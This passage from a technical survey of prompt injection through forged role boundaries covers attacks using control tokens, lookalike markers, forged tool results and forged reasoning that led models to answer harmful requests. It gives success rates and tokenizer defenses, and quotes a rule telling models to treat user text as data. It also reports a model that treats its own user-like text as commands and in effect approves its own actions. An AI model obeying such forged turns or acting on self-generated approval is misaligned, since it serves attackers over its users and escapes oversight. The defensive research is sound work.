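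Yang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction worded as a request for a verification code. The averages were 85.0% with no forged boundary, 92.0% with the boundary as text and 90.8% with its identifiers. Ministral stayed between 66% and 68% in all three versions, so neither the appearance nor the identifiers had much effect on it, even though its rate had room to rise.

### Forged tool results and system turns

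The identifier mattered much more when Yang and colleagues forged a tool result than when they forged a user turn. Only two of the five models had a template with a tool role, and across those two, average success was 33.1% with the identifiers and 7.4% without them. Nearly all of the difference came from Qwen3.8-27B, where success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral, the attack almost never worked with or without the identifiers.

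On Qwen3.8-27B, the forged tool result with its identifiers still succeeded less often than the bare instruction, which succeeded 89.9% of the time. The instruction was already in a user message, and presenting it as a tool result gave it less authority.

Zhan and colleagues' tests of forged tool results are consistent with this. Across four models, the forgeries succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often with the identifiers than without them, but even with the identifiers they succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system turn.

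Yang and colleagues' most surprising result was that forged system turns succeeded more often without the identifiers (68.0% on average) than with them (46.9%). On Llama, removing the identifiers raised success from 25.7% to 90.9%. This is probably because the model mainly answers the latest user message, and the identifiers moved the instruction out of that message and into a separate system turn.

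In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, removing the identifiers from a forged system turn had the opposite effect on the same model, lowering the attack's success rate from 98% to 40%. Without them, the instruction was only part of a tool result, which a model has less reason to obey. How much a failed forgery reduces an attack's success therefore depends on the authority of the surrounding message.

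### When the system message says to treat user text as data

Yang and colleagues reran their tests with one more sentence in the system message. It told the model to treat the user message as data to process and to ignore any instructions inside it.

| Model | No forged boundary | Boundary as ordinary text | Boundary with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
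| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 33.6% | 43.4% | 69.9% |

On these averages, appearance was worth 9.7 points and the identifier 26.5. The identifier's share of the gain rose from 19% to 73%.

Llama and Ministral account for most of the change. On both, the sentence stopped nearly all the plain injections but almost none of the forged turns whose markers kept their control-token identifiers. The sentence applied to "the user message", and a convincing boundary makes the attacker's text look like a different message. Converting the markers to ordinary text reduced the attack success rate by 48 points on Llama and 76 on Ministral.

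The effect of the sentence varied widely across the other models. With it, Gemma resisted nearly every attack, so the identifiers could add little. The sentence made no difference to gpt-oss-20b, which followed the attacker's instruction almost every time. On Qwen3.8-27B, forged turns in either encoding worked less well than the bare instruction. Forged tool results on that model depended almost entirely on the identifiers, succeeding 53.4% of the time with them and 0.7% without.

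### Why the two studies differ

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. One of Zhan and colleagues' alternative forged blocks also closely resembles the forged turn that Yang and colleagues used, with a short fake reply from the assistant followed by a new user message. The results for this model can therefore be set side by side:

| Where the forged turn was | Success as ordinary text | Success with identifiers | Difference (points) |
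|---|---|---|---|
| User message, task instruction only (Yang and colleagues) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.3 |
| User message, told to treat it as data (Yang and colleagues) | 50.0% | 98.3% | 48.3 |
| Tool result (Zhan and colleagues) | 45.4% | 100.0% | 54.6 |

The forged turn worked almost every time in all three settings when it contained the control-token identifiers, but its success as ordinary text varied widely. When the system message gave only a task, Llama had little reason to reject an instruction from the user, and a rough imitation of a new turn was enough. The imitation failed about half the time when the system message told Llama to distrust the user's text or when the text came from a tool.

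The tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues' attacker wanted a harmless code in the reply, while Zhan and colleagues' wanted the agent to call a harmful tool in place of the one the user needed. It may take stronger evidence of a real request to make a model call the harmful tool than to make it output the code. Neither study varied the task and the channel separately, so their results can't show how much each contributes. The role named in the forged turn explains little of the difference on Llama, where Zhan and colleagues measured gaps of 55 points for a forged user turn and 58 for a forged system turn.

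If an application has no other protection, encoding markers as ordinary text may barely reduce attacks from user messages. It helps most when the model already has a reason to distrust the surrounding text, as an agent does with tool results. Even then, split markers succeeded in 40% to 49% of Zhan and colleagues' main tests on Llama. Edelman and colleagues found that lookalike markers also fool current closed models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows, using role probes, that writing style can outweigh a message's real role.

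## How models infer who is speaking

Even when the tokenizer lets only the template produce control tokens, the model still has to use those tokens to identify the speaker. It must rely on the role word after the most recent control token and ignore anything in the text that suggests another speaker. Models often fail to do this, so lookalike markers, and even unmarked text in the right style, can pass for a message from someone else. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model internally treats text as belonging to a role other than the one it arrived in.

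### Three rules that agree on ordinary conversations

Edelman and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that follows the correct rule. In the first layer, each token takes in information from the token just before it. A role word such as "user" then carries a record of whether it follows a control token, a lookalike marker or neither. In the second layer, the model gives every earlier position *j* a score and reads the role word at the position that scores highest. Without a term that this rule doesn't need, the score is

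score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *r* + η*f*)

The value *n* is 1 if the token at *j* is a role word, *r* is 1 if a genuine control token comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if a lookalike does. The weight β is large enough that a role word after a marker outscores every other token, and κ breaks ties in favor of the latest one. The parameter η sets how much a lookalike counts relative to a control token. At η = 1 the two count equally, while at η = 0 the model follows the correct rule and nothing an attacker types can change the answer.

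In a conversation without lookalikes, *f* is 0 everywhere, so η has no effect on the output. Training on such conversations can't favor one value of η over another.

With different settings, the same small network can disregard markers and judge by content. For each word *x*, it compares how often users and tools write it:

ℓ(*x*) = log(*P*<sub>user</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>tool</sub>(*x*))

It then averages this over the nearby words and outputs "user" if the average is positive. User messages and tool results tend to contain different words, so this usually gives the right answer.

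| Rule | Ordinary conversation | User-like text in a tool result | Lookalike markers, tool-like text | Lookalike markers, user-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Trust any marker | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Trust only control tokens | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The construction shows what such a network can compute, but not which of the three rules training finds.

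Real conversations contain other shortcuts for identifying the speaker. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models learning to separate a trusted system role from an untrusted user role relied on the type of task and on how close a passage was to the start of the text. If system messages always come first in the training data, a model can identify them by position without using the role marker.

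### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues built role probes because a model's answers don't show directly which role it assigned to a passage. These probes are simple classifiers that read the role from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

Markers and style go together in real conversations. A user message has user markers and also reads like a question or a request, so a probe trained on real chats might learn to recognize requests instead of the markers. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one in five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences of 1,024 tokens for each model. The five copies of a passage had the same words, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They also added random filler to even out the position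 of the text, because some templates put reasoning before the assistant's answer.

For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role, *P*(role | *h*). A passage's score for a role, such as its user score, is the average probability of that role over the passage's tokens. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and correctly classified the roles in real conversations, which were not part of its training data.

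### The gardening conversation

The best-known test uses a short chat in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them indoors. The model writes private reasoning before each answer. With the correct markers, this reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers.

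Ye and colleagues then removed every marker. The score was still 83%, although the probe had learned only the effect of markers and the score should have dropped sharply without them. Next they put the whole conversation inside one user message. Text that had been reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, and text that had been an answer scored 92% as assistant text.

Style and markers evidently move the activations in the same direction, and style moved them further in this chat. But this was only one conversation, and the model, gpt-oss-20b, was a favorable choice. Ye and colleagues later reported that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but few separated reasoning as clearly as gpt-oss-20b.

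A larger test with 200 real conversations and four models moved the conversations into a tool result. This resembles an attack on an agent, where a stranger's text reads like a user's request.

| Model | User score with user markers | User score with tool markers | Tool score with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
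| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool markers lowered the user scores in the middle column by only 3 to 12 points. A model that identified the speaker by the markers would have had scores near zero there.

### From a mistaken role to a successful attack

A high score on a probe matters for security only if the model also acts on the mistake. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that adds text imitating a model's private reasoning to a user message or tool result, which the model may then treat as a conclusion it has already reached. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average against six OpenAI models. Without it, these models complied with at most 4% of the requests. Replacing the forged justification with an absurd one barely changed the success rate (60% against 63%), so the attack depended little on the quality of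 the argument.

Ye and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the forged passages, keeping the argument but removing the style of the target's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. They also removed parts of the style separately:

| What the rewrite removed | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
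| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary syntax | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

A rewrite can change more than its author intends, so the fall in success alone would not prove that role confusion was responsible. But the two columns fall together, and changing as little as one phrase lowered both. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

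Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. They suspect these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which would mean the models still infer the speaker from style. This is hard to check because outsiders can't run a probe on a closed model.

The connection also appeared in ordinary attacks on agents. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the words around it, using 212 framings. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that said the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

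To test whether such framings are simply better attacks, whatever role the model assigns, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that held the claimed role fixed. A user score 10 points higher still went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (*e*^0.601 ≈ 1.8).

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a weaker link between role confusion and attack success on two newer open models. They used 2,000 attacks per model and measured how closely the model's internal representation of the attacker's text resembled that of a system message. Successful attacks scored higher than harmless inputs 82% of the time on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 80% of the time on Gemma-4-26B, compared with 50% by chance. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. Measuring how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task identified successful attacks more reliably, at 95% and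 89%. Role confusion therefore probably only partly determines whether an attack works.

Models can also mistake who is speaking when no attacker is present. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that does this could in effect approve its own actions.

### Misreading a role or disregarding it

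A model that obeys the wrong person may have misread who was speaking, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and obeyed anyway. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions and found a case where the information was present. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts, yet its activations contained a readable signal about how it would resolve them. Disobedience is therefore weak evidence of role confusion unless researchers also examine the model's activations.

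Position also affects which role a model infers. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a genuine system message 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the unmarked text at the beginning had system scores near 100%, while the genuine system message scored about 5%. The model may stop representing the later part of a long system prompt as system text, which would help explain why that part has less influence.

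An instruction's position, role and wording usually change together, so Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied them separately. They sent 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two different names for the same output field, and used code to score nearly 1.9 million replies. An operator's policy came first, either as a real system message or as a user message labeled "Operator policy". On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was a real system message than when it was a labeled user message. This was true in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

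The effect of position depended on the model family and on message boundaries. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Qwen 3 generally followed the later message, while gpt-oss tended to follow the policy that came first in its developer message. Ye and colleagues' result on early text comes from gpt-oss-20b alone and may not carry over to Qwen. Laddha and colleagues measured replies, not activations, so their experiment can't show whether the models misread the system role or gave it little weight.

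### Would the model obey the real user?

Edelman and colleagues compared forged user requests with real ones in six closed models. For each model, they randomly drew more than 100 pairs, each containing a user task and a malicious task, from AgentDojo's office workspace. In the control condition, the real user asked for the malicious task after the user task was done. In the attack, the same request arrived in a tool result that imitated a later turn of the conversation. Dividing the attack's success rate by the control's gives the forgery's influence as a share of the real user's, while allowing for tasks that a model would refuse from anyone.

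| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

On four of the six models, the forged user had almost as much influence as the real one. Claude Opus 5's ratio was above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

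These tests made a generous assumption about the attacker. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that replaces some characters with codes, and this can spoil the layout of a forged turn. Edelman and colleagues turned off that escaping and let the attacker's text through unchanged. They then retested two models with escaping on:

| Model and format | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Ratio |
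|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, YAML | 57.3% | 49.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, JSON | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, JSON | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% |

The attack failed on Claude Opus 5 in YAML but worked after the researchers switched to JSON, another common data format. In the three cases with figures, escaping reduced the forged user's influence but left most of it. YAML's one success on one model is weak evidence that it would work as a defense, since the attack had not been refined at length to get around it.

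Edelman and colleagues also assumed that the companies' tokenizers keep reserved identifiers out of tool results. Outsiders can't confirm this for closed models. If a provider's tokenizer did convert the lookalikes into reserved identifiers, a tokenizer failure would explain part of the paper's findings.

AgentDojo's malicious tasks often look malicious, so models commonly refuse them. To avoid this, Edelman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 24 tasks about bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's from this pool, so a model can't easily recognize the attacker's task by its content. One task is to read the latest email and add any meeting to the calendar. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded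 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo.

### The "Who Said What" test

The forged turns in those experiments imitated a user's wording as well as the template's structure. To measure wording and structure separately, Edelman and colleagues devised a test called "Who Said What". They give the model a conversation, pick a short snippet that appears in it only once, and ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They then compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The model doesn't have to use a tool or decide whether to obey anyone.

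One version has misleading content but no false structure. It puts several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation inside a single message, so a user's words may sit in the middle of a tool result. The other version fills every message with random web text, which provides no useful content, and adds false structure by using lookalike markers to divide one message into what seem to be several. The researchers tried a range of lookalikes on each model and kept the most effective, so this version measures something close to a worst case.

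Different cues misled different models. Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes on false structure but hardly ever on misleading content, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on false structure. This explains why a forgery that combines both cues works on nearly all the models. Edelman and colleagues caution that the results depend on the exact wording of the question, and that the same model may rely on different cues in other contexts, so the comparison doesn't support a ranking of models.

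### Training against one cue

Developers can train a model to resist injections by showing it attacks together with the correct responses. Edelman and colleagues studied how this training affects role tracking in a toy two-layer transformer. User words and tool words each came from their own random distribution. The assistant's reply depended on whether the user or the tool had just spoken, so the model had to identify the speaker to predict the reply.

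Training had three stages, loosely modeled on how companies build chat models:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine control tokens, and content always matched the role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message whose words came from the wrong role's distribution. The correct reply still followed the true role.

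After the second stage, the model was nearly perfect on clean conversations and resisted lookalike markers, but misleading content led it to make errors. It attended almost entirely to nearby words, and it resisted the lookalike markers only because it attended little to markers of any kind.

The third stage fixed the errors on misleading content, but the model now relied on markers without distinguishing genuine control tokens from the ordinary ones it had seen in pretraining. False structure, previously harmless, now caused errors, and an attack that combined it with misleading content worked nearly as well as before. This is the problem with η in the constructed network. Neither of the last two stages contained a lookalike, so they did not train the model to reject one.

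Edelman and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a full-size model, Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on lookalike markers, and tested both on attacks that they had kept out of training. The figures are the shares of "Who Said What" questions that each version answered correctly:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on lookalike markers |
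|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lookalikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other lookalikes | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy resisted new examples of the kind of attack it had trained on. The copy trained on lookalikes even rejected imitations of Qwen's own markers, which were not in its training data. But resistance to one cue gave little or no protection against the other, so a developer who tests only for misleading content can get a perfect score from a model that accepts any forged boundary in its own format. Edelman and colleagues trained no copy on both kinds of attack, so broader training might still work.

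### Does the boundary exist inside the model?

Role markers do affect the model's activations, since Ye and colleagues' probes learned to distinguish roles using passages that differed only in their markers. Their conclusion from the gardening experiment that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in those activations, therefore can't be literally true. An appendix to the same paper more accurately describes the markers as weak offsets to the effect of style.

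Markers have a strong effect in some models. Zhan and colleagues measured identity gaps of 39 to 66 points on three of four model families. A model with no internal boundary would have responded the same way with or without the reserved identifiers.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of a marker. Ye and colleagues tested whether a genuine marker at the start of a long passage could keep the passage in its role when the style suggested another. Zhan and colleagues placed the marker just before the attacker's instruction, where it appeared to open a new turn. A model could treat a control token as strong evidence of a new speaker without inferring from its absence that the same speaker is continuing. Such a model would be vulnerable both to real markers in message text and to good imitations.

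Model choice may also explain some of the difference. The two groups tested no model in common, and the nearest match was in the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-8B was the model on which Zhan and colleagues found that the text of the markers had most of the effect, which is closer to Ye and colleagues' account.

Edelman and colleagues' control condition gives some indication of how much genuine markers matter in closed models, because a real user's message has them and the forged one, they assume, does not. Genuine markers added almost no influence on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, but forged user messages had about a third less influence than real ones on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. This comparison does not measure the identity gap, because the surrounding text also differed between the two conditions.

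A more direct test would run role probes on Zhan and colleagues' pairs of prompts, which have the same text but different identifiers. If the reserved identifiers raised the user or system score of the attacker's instruction, they would be working by changing the role that the model assigns to it. If the score stayed the same while the attack's success rate changed, the identifiers would be affecting behavior in a way the probes don't detect. Neither group reported this experiment.

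## Which input-handling defenses transfer to model pipelines

Some rules that made web servers, databases and file systems safer work just as well on input to a chat model. Others work only if the program that finally acts on the text follows a fixed grammar, which a language model doesn't. The remedy for SQL injection shows the difference most clearly and is also the one people most often propose for models.

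### The argument from parameterized queries

In the post that Willison quoted, Karpathy called the parsing of control tokens from input text "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". If so, the cure for SQL injection should work here too. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Role markers are delimiters, and applications put them in the same string as the data they enclose.
2. SQL injection had the same cause.
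3. Sending structure and data separately ended SQL injection.
4. Tokenizers can separate structure from data too, because a control token is a number and doesn't need a spelling.
5. Developers can therefore end forged role boundaries.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the fault of mixing commands with data back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who played that tone into the handset could phone for free. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases, web pages and command lines later had the same fault, and in each case the most robust fix was to separate commands from data. *StruQ* therefore proposes that language models accept instructions and data as two inputs instead of one string.

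The premises are sound, although parameterized queries took a long time to reduce SQL injection. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the attack dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults.

However, the conclusion holds only if the receiving program treats only the real delimiters as boundaries. Separating structure from data keeps those delimiters out of the data, but it doesn't keep out other text that the program might treat as a boundary.

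In a database query, a straight quotation mark ends a string but a curly one doesn't, however similar they look, unless an earlier step converts one into the other. The parser's source code defines these rules, so its developers can list every delimiter.

For a language model, *B* is much larger than *C*. Chen and colleagues measured this on two models trained on prompts with plain-text headings, each made of three hash marks, a word such as "instruction" and a colon. In 208 test prompts, the attacker's text contained a fake answer under a forged heading, followed by a new instruction to print a certain word. The researchers then altered the forged headings:

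| Change to the forged headings | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| All capitals | 92% | 92% |
| One hash mark instead of three | 91% | 90% |
| A typo in the word | 85% | 91% |
| Another word with a similar meaning | 61% | 73% |

Even headings with a different word in them worked most of the time. A database would have treated all of these altered headings as ordinary data. The genuine headings were also ordinary text, so the test measures only how exact the spelling has to be. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, misspelled imitations of real control tokens worked just as often as correctly spelled ones that lacked the tokens' identifiers.

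The argument therefore holds for reserved identifiers and fails for lookalike markers. Some critics reject the comparison with SQL injection altogether. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and concludes that the separation must happen outside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible while a model represents instructions and data in the same vector space.

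These objections concern how a model responds to its input, which nobody can guarantee. But a tokenizer is an ordinary program with exact rules, so a developer can guarantee that no message will produce a control token.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues designed a method called nameless tokenization that gives this guarantee. A nameless token has a reserved identifier and a learned vector, like any control token, but the encoder will not convert any text into it. The method requires no change to the model.

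The first part is a content encoder, an altered copy of the model's tokenizer. To make one, a developer saves the tokenizer to a file, empties its table of added tokens, removes the step that automatically adds sequence markers, and loads the result. The copy has the same vocabulary and splits text into subwords in the same way, but it can't convert text into any token ID that only the table could produce.

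The second part is a template layer that writes the control tokens:

1. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs.
2. It searches the resulting string for control strings and replaces each one with its reserved identifier. The template must have written all of them, because the messages aren't there yet.
3. It restores the messages and passes everything between one control token and the next to the content encoder as a single piece.

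When a user writes "Hello", for example, the content encoder receives the word "user", the line break and "Hello" together, because a tokenizer can merge characters across the boundary between the template's text and the message. If the software split the text there, the model might receive a token sequence unlike those in its training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this method produced the same tokens as standard tokenization for every attack-free prompt.

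A message therefore cannot produce any of the template's control tokens, as an unforgeable boundary requires. Nobody has to list dangerous strings or anticipate Unicode tricks. None of Yang and colleagues' 16,415 altered control strings produced a reserved identifier. Every character of the message also reaches the model unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues independently built an encoder on the same principle and found a case that emptying the table doesn't cover. In Kimi-K2, the identifiers of five tool markers belong to the base vocabulary, so the subword rules can produce them without the table. For such models, Zhan and colleagues' encoder splits the text into the fewest vocabulary entries possible without using a reserved identifier. Such a split always exists because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes. A developer should check for this case before relying on the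 guarantee.

The encoder changed no tokens in ordinary tool outputs, 545 from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, on any of the three models tested. Agents completed 69.0% of 57 AgentDojo tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. This difference is within the noise, but the test could not reliably have detected a change smaller than about 14 percentage points.

The guarantee doesn't cover callers who submit token identifiers, or software that stores the finished prompt as text and tokenizes it again. It also depends on the application marking the right text as untrusted. Yang and colleagues describe placeholders for messages, but a template also inserts descriptions of the agent's tools, which need the same treatment if they come from a third party. The model still receives everything the attacker wrote, including lookalike markers and plain-language instructions.

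### One document through each defense

Suppose a user asks an agent which marker ends a turn, and the agent fetches a documentation page containing the sentence "A turn ends with END-TURN," where END-TURN stands for the real spelling of a control token. Yang and colleagues compared nameless tokenization with three filters that rewrite such strings before tokenization. Stripping deletes them, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping replaces their characters with full-width versions. An application could also use the special-token flag or reject the text.

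| Defense | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | "A turn ends with", followed by a real end-of-turn token |
| Special-token flag | the whole sentence if the token is declared special, otherwise the same as with no defense |
| Rejection | nothing |
| Stripping | "A turn ends with ." |
| Masking | "A turn ends with [REMOVED]." |
| Escaping | "A turn ends with ＥＮＤ－ＴＵＲＮ." |
| Nameless tokenization | the whole sentence, as ordinary text |

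With no defense, a harmless page that quotes the marker ends its message early, and the rest of the page falls outside that message. Stripping or masking the marker removes the answer to the user's question. With escaping, the model's answer can look right, but a programmer who copies it into code will get the wrong characters. Only nameless tokenization and the flag, where it works, let the model quote the marker correctly.

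Rejection stops the request, and developers under pressure to fix the error may turn the protection off. SemanticDiff shows a change to LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, made after tiktoken's error interrupted a document search. The change let developers adjust the check, but a developer who allows the string as a control token removes both the error and the protection.

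Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 24 documents in which a malicious page continues with a forged system turn. The forgery worked in all 24 with standard tokenization and in one with nameless tokenization. The sample is small, and the same model improved much less in the main experiment, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 71.3%.

### How well the filters stop attacks

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran their 296 short tasks with each defense in place. The rates below are averages over five models, or two for forged tool results:

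| Attack | No defense | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forged boundary | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

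Stripping and masking worked better than nameless tokenization against forged user turns because they remove the marker's text as well as its identifier. On Ministral 3 8B, stripping cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.8%, while nameless tokenization cut it only to 67.2%. This advantage disappears when the attacker misspells the markers, because misspelled markers aren't on the filter's list. They worked 93.0% of the time under every defense. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore misspell them, and the best attack against each of the four defenses succeeds 93% to 95% of the time.

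The same is true when the system message tells the model to treat the user's message as data. The best attack then averaged 69.9% with no defense and between 43% and 47% with each of the four defenses. Each is worth having in that case, but none is clearly safer than the others.

The defenses differ most on forged tool results. Masking nearly doubled their success rate, while nameless tokenization reduced it to 7.4%. On Ministral, a forged tool result never worked with its real identifiers, but succeeded 76.7% of the time once a filter had masked its markers with a placeholder. The placeholder seems to have helped the attack, since deleting the markers instead left the rate at 1.7%.

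Nameless tokenization backfired on the forged system turn, which succeeded more often without its identifiers (68.0% against 46.9%). All three filters also raised the rate. The average for nameless tokenization combines increases on some models with a decrease on another. Besides the sharp rise on Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma 4 31B and from zero to 27.0% on Ministral. It fell on Qwen3.8-27B and barely changed on gpt-oss-20b.

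This is a real drawback if an attacker happens to use a forged system turn, but an attacker who can choose would do better with a forged user turn, which worked better on all five models after the defense (92.8% on average). Judging a tokenizer defense by one attack can still be misleading. Testing only forged system turns would have suggested that nameless tokenization makes models less safe, while testing only forged tool results would have suggested that it nearly solves the problem.

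### What the filters cost honest users

The filters and nameless tokenization are about equally strong against an attacker who misspells the markers, so their effect on benign text is a better basis for choosing between them. They had almost no effect on ordinary tasks, where accuracy was between 88.6% and 89.1% in every condition.

To measure the performance loss when a message does contain control strings, Yang and colleagues built a delimiter fidelity probe of 200 items. Each item is a user message with a short transcript that contains the model's own control strings. The model has to copy the transcript exactly, name the first marker in it, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED".

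| Defense | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The undefended models did badly because the marker strings had become control tokens, and copying a control token can end the model's own turn. Stripping removed the markers, so there was nothing to copy or count. Masking and escaping let a model count and redact the markers, and they did slightly better than nameless tokenization on redaction. But no model could copy the original text after a filter had changed it.

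The probe measures how much a filter damages such text, not how often the text occurs. Such text is probably rare in most applications, since none of the 562 tool responses in Zhan and colleagues' test changed under their encoder. But it could be routine for a coding assistant working on chat software or a security team reading attack logs.

### Escaping for the wrong parser

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, examined Handlebars, which fills values into templates and is the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Handlebars escapes a variable's value for HTML if the developer puts double braces around the variable, but inserts the value unchanged if the developer uses triple braces. Some developers may believe that such escaping already protects their prompts from untrusted text.

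HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets, quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs. It therefore breaks role markers made with angle brackets, but leaves those made with square brackets, colons or hash marks. Rashidi tested seven formats on four models, with 16 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the model to abandon its task and output a set word. The effect is clearest on GPT-4o mini:

| Format of the prompt and forged markers | Markers that survive escaping | Success unescaped | Success escaped |
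|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | none | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | none | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | a third | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | all | 88% | 88% |
| Speaker names with colons | all | 100% | 100% |
| No markers | not applicable | 88% | 90% |

With only 16 scenarios, the figure for any one format is uncertain, but the pattern matches what we would expect from the characters each format uses. The pattern could hardly appear in the other models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed the attacker more than 90% of the time with or without escaping, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

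Rashidi sent the prompts to hosted services as ordinary text, so these differences come from how the markers look. Rashidi expects the choice of braces to matter more on a server whose tokenizer converts typed markers into control tokens. Escaping would then protect some templates from forged identifiers by luck, and a developer who switched to a model with different markers could lose that protection without noticing.

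### The six rules, applied to a model

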